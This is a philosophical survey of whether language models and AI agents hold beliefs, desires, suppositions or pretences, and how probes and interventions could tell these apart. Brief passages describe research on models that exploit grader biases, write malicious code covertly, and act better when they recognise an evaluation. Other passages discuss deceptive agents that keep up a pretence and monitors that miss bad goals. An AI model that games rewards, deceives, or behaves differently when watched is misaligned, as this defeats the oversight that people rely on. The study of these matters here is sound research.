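A researcher could attempt something similar with a network. She would change its activations so that a probe read "same" instead of "different", and adjust the rule the network applied so that its outputs did not change. On Pautz's view, the probe would then be wrong about what the network believed. This verdict is less compelling for the network than for the hominid, who can still see that the colours are different, because a network may have no experiences to settle the question. It would also be difficult to make the adjustment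 work for everything else the network might do with the information. The argument therefore gives some reason not to define belief by a probe's reading, but a probe could still be good evidence of belief in ordinary cases.

### Do language models act on goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act, and they find strong evidence that the models represent the world. They consider five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. The Othello network provides evidence that several of these conditions are met. Probes misidentified the contents of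 squares only 1.7% of the time. When researchers left games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves out of training, the network played equally well in those games, so it was not just repeating memorised games.

None of this shows that a network has desires, and an interpretationist attributes beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that a language model cannot act because it only produces text. They reply that some models now control robotic arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

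Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence from games comes from experiments that Mei and colleagues published in 2024. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the responder rejects the proposal, neither player gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it tended to demand less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think such adjustments suggest that the models could use game theory to deal with other agents.

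This is weak evidence of stable goals. Earlier text influences everything a language model writes, so its play might change when its role changes even if it had no strategy. And even if the higher offers were strategic, they would still fit more than one explanation. A proposer might offer half the money because it believes that the responder would reject a smaller offer, or because it wants to be fair.

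Those models are also old, and Goldstein and Levinstein find newer coding agents more striking. These agents break a large task into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the bug and wants the tests to pass. But Goldstein and Levinstein see several difficulties with this. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the agents' behaviour may come from many separate influences in training and prompting rather than from a unified set of desires.

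It doesn't seem to matter that users set the goals. A locksmith who opens a door only because a customer asked him to still wants to open it. These systems can also be given memory. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, whose characters used a language model together with a written record of what they had observed, concluded and planned. One character, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers to plan the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like this have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory, and on every viable version of dispositionalism that does not require experience.

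The possibility of a patchwork is more serious, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a language model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the biggest threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. One reply is that each conversation produces a different agent, so the agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. A second reply is that the same goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the varied behaviour, in which case the model may often say things it doesn't believe.

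If each conversation has its own agent, we learn little about one agent by testing another. The hypothesis that the model always wants to please is hard to refute, because almost any answer is compatible with it. Goldstein and Levinstein would like researchers to measure whether models' strategies in games persist when the prompt changes, and they leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They also think the question will be easier to answer for those who, like Fodor, look at internal causes, because researchers have complete access to a network's internals but limited evidence about its behaviour.

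### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less optimistic about internal access. They criticise the method of finding an internal state and checking it against a list of the typical features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They mainly object that an accepted proposition could have the same features. If a model treats something as settled for practical purposes, this will affect its output, may occur across many subjects, and will have to be reasonably consistent with other things it treats as settled.

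Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake, as it did for the person about to climb a ladder. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones does not show how the model's state would change if more were at stake. Friedman and Duede leave open whether some probe could show this, but they say that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

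They propose changing the evidence and the practical stakes and observing what the system then takes to be true. For example, a coding agent might have to delete some files and take for granted that a backup exists. Researchers could add a log entry showing that the last backup failed. Separately, they could leave the evidence alone and tell the agent that the files are either scratch work or a company's only customer records.

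The results would need careful interpretation, because stakes affect what people do even when they act only on their beliefs. The woman on her way to work could be equally confident that she had locked her door whatever the stakes, but go back to check only if she had a lot to lose. Similarly, an agent that stops to look for the backup only when the files matter may be equally confident in both cases that the backup exists. To test this, researchers could add a small bet on whether the backup exists, with the same payoff whichever files are involved. If the agent took the same odds in both conditions but took the backup's existence for granted only when little was at stake, that would suggest that its acceptance changed while its belief stayed the same.

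Some philosophers think that belief itself is fragmented, so that different contexts call up different beliefs in the same person. If they are right, variation across contexts would not show that a state was mere acceptance. Friedman and Duede mention this view as another that would be difficult to test with probes, but it also makes their own test less decisive.

More broadly, they propose studying language models as participants in conversations. Researchers would vary a model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They also want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false.

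Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show why behaviour should guide the search for mechanisms. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Scientists studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned that prey produce much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt, and when they used those signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a researcher who probed a model only with isolated true and false sentences might never produce the conditions in which belief and acceptance differ.

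They illustrate their approach with an experiment that Geng and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers asked language models moral and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. Afterwards, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted significantly.

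This matters to anyone who deploys a model in long conversations, but it isn't a severe test of belief. A model that merely went along with the documents in its context could also change both its answers and its choices. Friedman and Duede accept that the results can be described without mentioning belief, and are willing to set aside whether language models have mental states. Their proposal for separating belief from acceptance is therefore still a design for an experiment.

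### Two sets of attitudes, one set of choices

A deeper difficulty for the view that behaviour settles the attitude is that all of an agent's choices together may fit several combinations of belief and desire. In the case of the woman who went on to work, further observations could have shown which explanation was right. But Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson used, allows cases that no further choices would resolve.

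Jeffrey's theory assigns a credence P and a utility V to every proposition that the agent considers, including propositions about what she does. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is an average weighted by their credences:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The agent prefers A to B if V(A) is greater than V(B). We can set the scale so that a tautology, such as "the door is locked or it isn't", has a utility of 0. Now choose a number c for which cV(A) + 1 is positive for every proposition A, and define:

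P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + 1)

V′(A) = V(A)/(cV(A) + 1)

The new credences still add up to 1. For every proposition, P′ × V′ equals P × V, so the averaging rule still holds. V′ is higher whenever V is higher, so the agent's preferences stay in the same order. Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) has a chapter on these equivalent descriptions.

Suppose a robot guard has a credence of 0.5 that a door is locked, and assigns a utility of 1 to the door being locked and −1 to it being unlocked. The guard can patrol or stay where it is. It has a credence of 0.3 that it patrols and the door is locked, 0.2 that it patrols and the door is unlocked, 0.2 that it stays and the door is locked, and 0.3 that it stays and the door is unlocked. The table shows the original attitudes and the alternative with c = 0.5.

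| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The guard patrols | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| The door is locked or unlocked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The guard stays | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| The door is unlocked | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Under both descriptions, the guard ranks the propositions in the same order and patrols. But under the original description, it has no idea whether the door is locked and cares equally about the good and bad outcomes. Under the alternative, it is fairly confident that the door is locked but would regard an unlocked door as a disaster. In this example, c can take any value between −1 and 1. At 0.9, the guard's credence that the door is locked would be 0.95, and at −0.9 it would be 0.05. So we can learn almost nothing from the guard's preferences about how likely it thinks the door is to be locked.

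They do give some information about credences. Each alternative description multiplies the guard's credences in two propositions of equal utility by the same factor, so if the guard considers one twice as likely as the other, this remains true on every alternative description. Only comparisons between propositions of different utility can change.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the conditions for the general result, which Ethan Bolker proved. The set of propositions must be closed under "not" and "or", including "or" applied to infinitely many alternatives, and every proposition must be divisible into more specific ones. The agent must be able to rank all the propositions except the contradiction, and her preferences must be continuous. If A and B are incompatible, "A or B" must fall between them in her ranking, or level with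 both if she is indifferent between them.

The last condition concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. We join each by "or" to a third proposition that the agent likes more or less than them, and see whether she is indifferent between the results. The answer must be the same whichever third proposition we choose. Given all these conditions, some pair of credences and utilities fits the agent's preferences, but the utilities are unique only up to transformations of this kind, combined with changes of zero and unit. The guard's few propositions don't meet the conditions, but the transformation still preserves its preferences. The conditions are needed to show that an agent's preferences allow no alternatives besides those the transformations produce.

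The ambiguity disappears if utilities have no upper or lower bound, because any c other than 0 would then make cV + 1 negative for some proposition. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, another remedy is to add the agent's own judgements about which of two propositions is more probable.

Leonard Savage's decision theory, which economists use more often, does give unique credences. But it requires agents to rank artificial gambles, such as ones in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, and it assumes that an outcome's value does not depend on which state of the world produced it. Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that such results give no good reason to think that choices determine beliefs and desires, and that Lewis was right to deny that they do.

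Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on existing theorems will face one of three problems. The theorems may leave several interpretations open, they may not apply to ordinary people, or they may require information that the interpreter cannot get without already knowing some of Karla's attitudes.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises similar worries about what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes derived from its internal processes. It draws on an argument from Quine and Davidson that incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, there may be no unique series of beliefs and desires to record, and the log will partly reflect the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract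 concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on which attitudes a system can have.

Jeffrey's case suggests that such a log could still be useful. It could record the guard's preferences, which are the same under all the descriptions. Those preferences would be enough to predict the guard's choices, but not to tell whether it was being honest when it said that the door was equally likely to be locked or unlocked.

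### Ways of choosing between interpretations

An interpretationist might say that the two attributions describe the same facts. Davidson compared different interpretations of a person to measurements in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperature with different numbers. The comparison is less convincing for the guard, because the two credences differ in more than their units. If doors like this one are locked half the time, a credence of 0.5 is well calibrated and a credence of 0.75 is not.

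Another option is to require that the agent be reasonable. Someone who pulls her leg away from a biting dog could want more pain and believe that pulling away will cause it, but no sensible interpreter would say so. Similarly, if the guard had found the door locked on half of its previous visits, we should prefer the description on which its credence is 0.5. This works well for agents who respond sensibly to evidence, but people don't always do so, and interpreters may disagree about what is sensible. Assuming that a system's desires are reasonable is also risky. A safety monitor that always chose the interpretation with the most decent goals would tend to miss systems with bad goals, which are the ones it is meant to detect.

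Researchers could also collect more kinds of behaviour, such as a language model's answers when asked which of two things it thinks more likely. These comparisons would remove the ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory if the answers were sincere. Davidson rejected an earlier method of Frank Ramsey's because it used bets described in sentences that the agent had to understand, so the interpreter would already need to know her language. This is less of an obstacle with language models, which are trained on our own languages, but a model might be answering in character or telling users what they want to hear. Researchers would need to know which answers the model believed before they could use them as evidence of belief.

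Finally, researchers could look inside the guard's network. Suppose they found a quantity that was 0.5 when the guard was deciding whether to patrol, rose when the guard saw someone lock the door, and stayed the same when they changed the reward for finding it locked. That would be a reason to identify the quantity with the guard's credence and to prefer the original description. Two guards that would make all the same choices could differ in this respect. Anyone who takes that difference to settle what the guards believe has given up the view that behaviour alone settles it, and is relying instead on the internal state's causes and effects.

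## The view that internal causal role settles the attitude

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. The role consists of what produces the state, how it combines with other states and what it produces in turn. A functionalist would call the quantity in the robot guard's network a credence because of what changes it and what it leads the guard to do. "Belief box" is a label for a role of this kind, and functionalists try to say what the role is.

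If functionalism is right, researchers could in principle tell whether a network's internal state is a belief, a desire or a pretence by tracing both its causes and its effects. They are well placed to attempt this, since they can record every activation and alter any of them. But they would need descriptions of each attitude's causal role that are precise enough to test.

### Smith's description of the two roles

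Michael Smith's version of direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from desires by their causal roles. He gave it in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), while defending David Hume's view that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire, and repeated it in 1994. In his account, perceiving that something is not so tends to remove a belief that it is so, but not a desire that it be so, and the desire disposes the agent to bring it about.

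Sobel and Copp give other counterexamples besides the driver and the fair-weather fan. Fred sees enormous storm clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. Their beliefs persist despite contrary appearances, so by the first half of Smith's description they look like desires. A network may well have beliefs like Jim's, which no prompt would change because its training text repeated the facts so often.

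The second half of the description helps here. Jim is not disposed to bring it about that 2 + 2 = 4, and Fred does nothing to prevent the rain. Fred leaves his umbrella at home, as we would expect of someone who believes the day will be dry. So a researcher who checked only whether a state survives contrary evidence would misclassify Fred and Jim, but one who also checked what the state leads to would probably classify them correctly.

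Sobel and Copp also consider a test in which the incoming state need not be a perception. We introduce any state with the content not-p and see whether it displaces the original state. A belief that p would give way to a belief that not-p, whereas a desire that p can often coexist with a desire that not-p. But states other than beliefs can also give way. An intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to go, and a desire to see Paris tends to give way to a settled contentment with not having seen it. Steering a network has the same weakness. A researcher who adds a direction for "the door is open" introduces a state with that content but of unknown type, so if another state disappeared, she would learn little about either one.

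Evidence for p also helps distinguish a desire that p from a belief that p. Lauria (2017) discusses the intuition that nobody can desire what they represent as already actual. If the intuition is correct, an agent's desire for the door to be locked ends when the agent sees that it is locked, whereas a belief that it is locked gets stronger. If the intuition is wrong, the desire continues but gives the agent nothing to do unless somebody comes to unlock the door. A researcher should therefore present the system with evidence for p as well as evidence against it.

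Desires also do more than cause action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory on which only dispositions to act are essential to desire, but notes that someone who wants tea will also find its absence unpleasant, keep thinking about it and judge that tea would be a good idea. Smith offered his description as a rough statement of one difference among others. It seems best to treat each role as a cluster of tendencies, so that a state can lack one of them and still fill the role.

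This does not remove the circularity, because an agent's belief will fade only if the agent believes the evidence. Functionalists usually reply that we can define the roles together. The rules of chess define check as an attack on the king, and the king as the piece that a player must not leave in check, but people can still learn the game. Similarly, we could describe a whole pattern in which, for example, perception changes some states and these combine with others to produce action. We could then look for states in a network that fit the pattern. The drawback is that we can't test one state in isolation.

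### A door, a window and two quantities

An agent in a room wants to get outside. If it tries the window, it has a 0.6 chance of getting out. If it tries the door, it gets out if the door is unlocked and not otherwise. Let c be its credence that the door is locked, and let being outside have a utility of 10. Let L be the utility of the door's being locked at the end. The agent can also make sure that the door is locked, at a cost of 1, and then try the window. Its expected utilities are:

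window: 0.6 × 10 + cL

door: (1 − c) × 10 + cL

lock the door, then window: 0.6 × 10 + L − 1

| c | L | Window | Door | Lock, then window | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Tries the window |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 5 | Tries the door |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | Locks the door and tries the window |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 10 | Tries the window |

Lowering the agent's credence from 0.9 to 0.2 makes it use the door instead of the window. The switch comes at 0.4, where the two routes are equally likely to work. Raising L from 0 to 5 while the credence is 0.2 makes the agent lock the door. Both quantities concern the same content, that the door is locked, but they have different effects.

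In the last row, the agent values a locked door just as much as in the row above, but it is already fairly sure that the door is locked, so checking isn't worthwhile. It would check only if L exceeded 10. A researcher who strengthened the desire without raising L above 10 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that she had found nothing.

A change in behaviour can also mislead her, because the agent would switch from the window to the door if she had accidentally given it a liking for doors worth more than 5 units. To rule this out, she could give the agent a different task, such as telling a visitor whether to bring a key. If she had lowered its credence that the door is locked, its advice should change, whereas a liking for doors would make no difference. A belief is available for any goal to which it is relevant, which is probably the most useful part of its role for testing.

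### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers illustrates thought logging with a sample log for a chess program. It contains the goal of winning, a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A full log would be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or those that meet a criterion the user sets.

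He also proposes extending the basic log with "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. But on a functionalist view, the basic log must already include some of those links, because what produced a state is part of what makes it a judgement or a goal.

Chalmers thinks such logs are possible because philosophers have made progress on what gives mental states their contents. He finds two kinds of principle in most of their theories. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of evolution or training. For example, certain neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. Probes rely on this kind of principle. According to use principles, which interventions rely on, what a state represents depends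 on the processing and behaviour it drives.

Chalmers presents these mainly as principles about content, but one of his use principles also concerns attitude type. On that principle, a system desires p, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. He thinks some version of this is part of what believing and desiring are, so he expects it to hold for AI systems even if their psychology is otherwise unlike ours.

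Chalmers's example of a thermostat shows why a test for attitude type needs both principles. The thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Chalmers calls these generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind. Once the room reaches 70, the setting and the reading are both 70, and a probe could predict the room's temperature from either. If someone then opened a window, the reading would fall with the temperature, while the setting would stay at 70 and turn on the boiler, which is the difference Smith described.

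Chalmers reviewed the main tools at the start of 2025 and found that three of them did poorly on attitudes other than belief. One was causal tracing, the kind of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used for the Eiffel Tower. Researchers present it as a way of locating beliefs or knowledge, and Chalmers suggests that they might extend it to sentences beginning "It is 50% likely that" or "My goal is that". But a network could also produce such sentences as lines for a character, so locating the source of the words would not be enough to locate a goal.

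Probes have a similar limitation, since researchers lack labelled examples of a network's goals. In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to determine which name the network had bound to which country. Together the probes could recover a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. This is an advance in reading contents, since it doesn't require a separate probe for each proposition, but the researcher still has to supply the attitude. Chalmers found no clear sign of goals in sparse autoencoders, and he thinks they are also better suited to single concepts than to propositions.

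A model's written reasoning may state its goals and probabilities outright, but Chalmers questions whether we can trust those statements. The method is also limited to systems that reason in writing. We could train other systems to report their internal states accurately, but Chalmers points out that this would be the same problem as thought logging.

### Words from the middle of a network

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation vector from the middle of a network into a ranked list of words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers computed the slopes between the activations h at that layer and the final-layer activations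 at the same position or later, and averaged them over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and then applies the network's usual conversion from final activations to token probabilities. This gives a list of the words that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to produce. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out what the model is disposed to produce in general, rather than what it is about to produce next.

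The lists are often revealing. In a model that the researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems grading it, the lists included "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, it wrote out the numbers, and the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words the model never wrote.

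These are contents, and most are not whole propositions. "Reward" might appear because the model wants a reward, believes that a certain answer will get one, or is reading about rewards. Chalmers made the same point about concepts before this tool existed. In his example, a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

The word "fictional" comes closest to naming an attitude. It appeared when a model was playing a character other than Claude, which is roughly what Leslie's theory of pretence would lead us to look for, but also when a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. The word seems to describe the model's own replies in the role-play and the situation around the model in the evaluation. Someone who saw only the word could not tell which it described, and so could not tell whether the model was pretending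 or believed that somebody else was pretending.

The lens is more informative about attitude type when researchers combine it with interventions. When the team removed the representations associated with being in an evaluation, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. We would expect removing a belief to have this sort of effect, because someone who stops believing that she is being watched may behave differently. Removing an acceptance could also have this effect, if the model had merely been treating the situation as a test to be on the safe side.

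According to a summary by Anthropic, once "France" is active in this part of Claude's processing, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This flexibility is typical of belief, but suppositions have it too, since a person asked to suppose that she has woken up in France can name all three. In the same summary, Anthropic reports that Claude could still recall simple facts when researchers prevented it from using these representations. A thought log that relied on the lens alone might therefore leave out much of what the model believes.

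### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal representation of truth should count as belief-like. Such a representation marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and the model uses that mark in generating text. They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These criteria can be tested against supposition and desire, though they were not designed to separate belief from either.

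Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly correct on questions whose answers the researchers know and the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because, if beliefs are worth attributing to a model, its true beliefs should help explain its success. A representation of what the model wants would normally fail this test, since there is no reason to expect desires to match facts, such as those of geography. It could pass in a narrow domain that the system controls, just as a thermostat's setting matches the temperature of a room it has warmed.

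Suppositions are harder to exclude. In Nichols and Stich's theory, the box for suppositions starts with everything the person believes, minus whatever conflicts with the premise. If a network worked this way and was supposing that a certain door was locked, it would still mark "Paris is in France" as true in the supposed situation. A representation of what is true in that situation would therefore score well on a standard list of facts. To rule out supposition, the researchers would have to include questions on which the supposed and real situations differ.

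Coherence requires the marks to obey logic or the axioms of probability, at least approximately, and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. A researcher can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1.

A supposition passes this test completely. To suppose that p is, on the usual account, to replace one's credence in each q with one's credence in q given p:

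P(q given p) = P(q and p) / P(p)

These conditional credences obey all the axioms. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that too many structures other than belief are coherent, such as a sentence's truth at a particular possible world.

Desires fit the rules of probability less well than beliefs do. The probability of "A and B" can never exceed the probability of A, but the utility of "A and B" can exceed the utility of A. A homeowner who is afraid of burglars gains little from a locked front door if the back door is open, so she values having both doors locked more than having the front one locked. Researchers could use such pairs to test whether a quantity in a network behaves like a credence or a utility.

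Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities would also work on plants. Existing truth probes provide mixed evidence of such uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement, because researchers would find it hard to use a representation that varied from subject to subject. Uniformity does not distinguish belief from other attitudes. Desires could also meet the requirement, if a network represented everything it wanted along one direction. And if a network encoded what it believed and what it supposed in the same way, a perfectly uniform probe would respond to both.

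The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to employ the representation "in a role appropriate for belief". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is leaving the house in the rain and doesn't want to get wet, then asking whether it should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

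The example also shows that a supposition could easily pass for a belief. The model is not leaving any house, and presumably it only supposes that it is raining for the sake of the question. If the researcher altered its representation of the rain, its recommendation would probably change, even though it never believed that it was raining. Altering its representation of not wanting to get wet might also change the recommendation.

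How a model uses a representation also depends on its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to perform better when its beliefs become more accurate, but they note that a model that aims to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs and would behave quite differently. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success at all. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she is still using the map. He expressly limits his own conditions for representation to states that are meant to fit the world, so they would not identify a desire either.

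So we must rely mostly on the use criterion to identify beliefs, but it mentions the role of belief without describing it in detail. The criteria also concern a model's state at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what to require of a model's beliefs as they change during a conversation, but suppositions differ most clearly from beliefs in how they change. A request to suppose that the door is locked should be enough to produce a supposition but not a belief.

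### Truth as a standard of correctness

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, instead distinguish belief from attitudes such as imagining by its standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone can imagine that he is the head chef of a French restaurant without error when he isn't, but if he believes it, its falsity alone makes his belief defective, even if it gives him useful confidence in the kitchen. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but snow has no beliefs, so carrying accurate information is not enough for belief.

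Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states with truth as their standard. Its internal states are supposed to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be a fault if it did this better. Contradictions would not be a fault either, because the training text is full of them. But if developers go on to reward the model for truthful answers, its states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think this might also happen if developers deliberately choose true text for training, or connect the model to the world through a camera.

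They also propose a way to measure credence in models that have beliefs. After the question "Is it the case that p?", we add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, as(p), and of all those that dissent, ds(p):

credence in p = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to assenting, 0.2 to dissenting and 0.2 to changing the subject, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues say this will not work for a model that has learned to lie. It would presumably also fail for a model answering in character, so we would have to rule out pretence before relying on the number.

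On this account, the standard comes from what the states are for, which depends on how developers made the model, so the account is not functionalist in this section's sense. Two networks could have the same weights, one because its developers rewarded truthfulness and the other by coincidence. They would compute the same things, but it seems only the first would have beliefs. Someone could distinguish the two networks using the developers' records, but not by reading their activations.

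Training for truthfulness is also not enough to establish which of a model's states are supposed to be true, and on which occasions. Developers reward the same model for writing good fiction, and when it writes in a story that the prisoner's door is locked, the state behind the sentence may be doing what it should. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

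Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to understand direction of fit causally, as Smith does, or in terms of what the attitudes ought to do. *A State of Besire* (2021) briefly explains the contrast. Sobel and Copp think the normative version is also circular. On this version, people ought to hold a belief only if it is true, but may properly have a desire that is not satisfied. This assumes that we already know which states can be true and which can only be satisfied. The objection has less force against Hofweber and colleagues, who can appeal to an independent fact about what training rewarded.

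The two approaches should often agree in practice. If training has favoured certain states because they were true, those states will tend to change when the evidence changes. A researcher who finds this pattern therefore has some reason to think that truth is the standard for those states.

### Tests for the four attitudes

Suppose that a researcher has studied the earlier agent that wants to get outside, and has found an internal state that means that the door is locked. The table shows what should happen in five tests for each type of attitude. The predictions combine Smith's description with the features of supposition and pretence from earlier sections.

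| Test | Belief | Desire | Supposition | Pretence | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent that the door is unlocked | The state fades and the agent uses the door | The state persists and the agent locks the door | The state persists during the exercise | The state persists during the game | The agent takes what it sees as real, and not as part of an exercise or game |
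| Strengthen the state | The agent tries the window | The agent locks the door, then tries the window | Its conclusions in the exercise change, but not its route out | Its conduct in the game changes, but not its route out afterwards | The intervention changes nothing else, and the attitude was weak enough for the change to matter |
| Ask the agent to advise a visitor about bringing a key | It tells the visitor to bring one | The state does not affect the advice | The state does not affect advice outside the exercise | The state does not affect advice outside the game | The agent wants to help and is answering sincerely |
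| Call off any exercise or game | The state persists | The state persists | The state fades | The state fades | The agent accepts the instruction and has no reason to keep up the act |
| Watch what the agent does while the state is active | It avoids the door | It checks the lock | It draws conclusions but does not act on them | It acts as if it were locked in | The researcher can tell reasoning from action |

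If all the assumptions held, three of these tests would be enough. Showing the agent an unlocked door would identify belief. Calling off the exercise or game would separate desire from supposition and pretence, and watching the agent would separate supposition from pretence. The remaining tests guard against cases like Fred's. He would keep his belief even after seeing an unlocked door, but he would still tell the visitor to bring a key.

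Robots are easier to judge by watching them than chatbots are, because a chatbot both reasons and acts by producing text. Agents that use software tools are also easier to judge than chatbots, because they can write about deleting a file without issuing the command that deletes it.

Telling the agent to stop pretending works as a test only when the pretence is open. A deceptive agent has a reason to keep pretending, and may suspect that the instruction is meant to expose it. Nichols and Stich's theory suggests that the researcher might do better to look for a second representation, of the door as unlocked, and check whether the agent uses it to plan its own route.

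Several of the assumptions are themselves about the agent's attitudes, for example, that it believes what it sees and wants to help the visitor. So the researcher can only look for the set of attitudes that best fits all the results.

An internal state may not fit the role of any single attitude. It might fade on contrary evidence, as a belief would, but also lead the agent to lock the door whatever its other goals were, as a desire might. Or it might play the role of a belief in one conversation and of a supposition in the next, with no instruction to mark the change. A functionalist would have no reason to insist that such a state must really be a belief or a desire, since on this view only its role could make it one.

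## The view that belief and desire may not fit these systems

If a researcher runs all these tests on a network and finds no state that plays the role of a belief or a desire, she may have missed one, or the network may have none. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) considered the second possibility for people in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if certain neural networks turn out to be the best models of human memory, then people do not have beliefs. They did not claim that the networks were good models, and they expected some readers to reject the networks because they rejected that conclusion.

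Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion is a form of eliminativism, the claim that a supposed category of things does not exist. Chemists, for example, once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but stopped believing in it when they had a better theory. But a theory can also be badly wrong about things that do exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but we still accept that the planets he described exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case, so we have to judge whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to what the old one described.

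Ramsey, Stich and Garon think common sense treats each belief as a separate state with its own meaning and effects, an assumption they call propositional modularity. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. A butler says he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which.

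### One set of weights for everything

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network for which such questions seem to have no answer. The network, called Network A, had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two sentences it had not been trained on.

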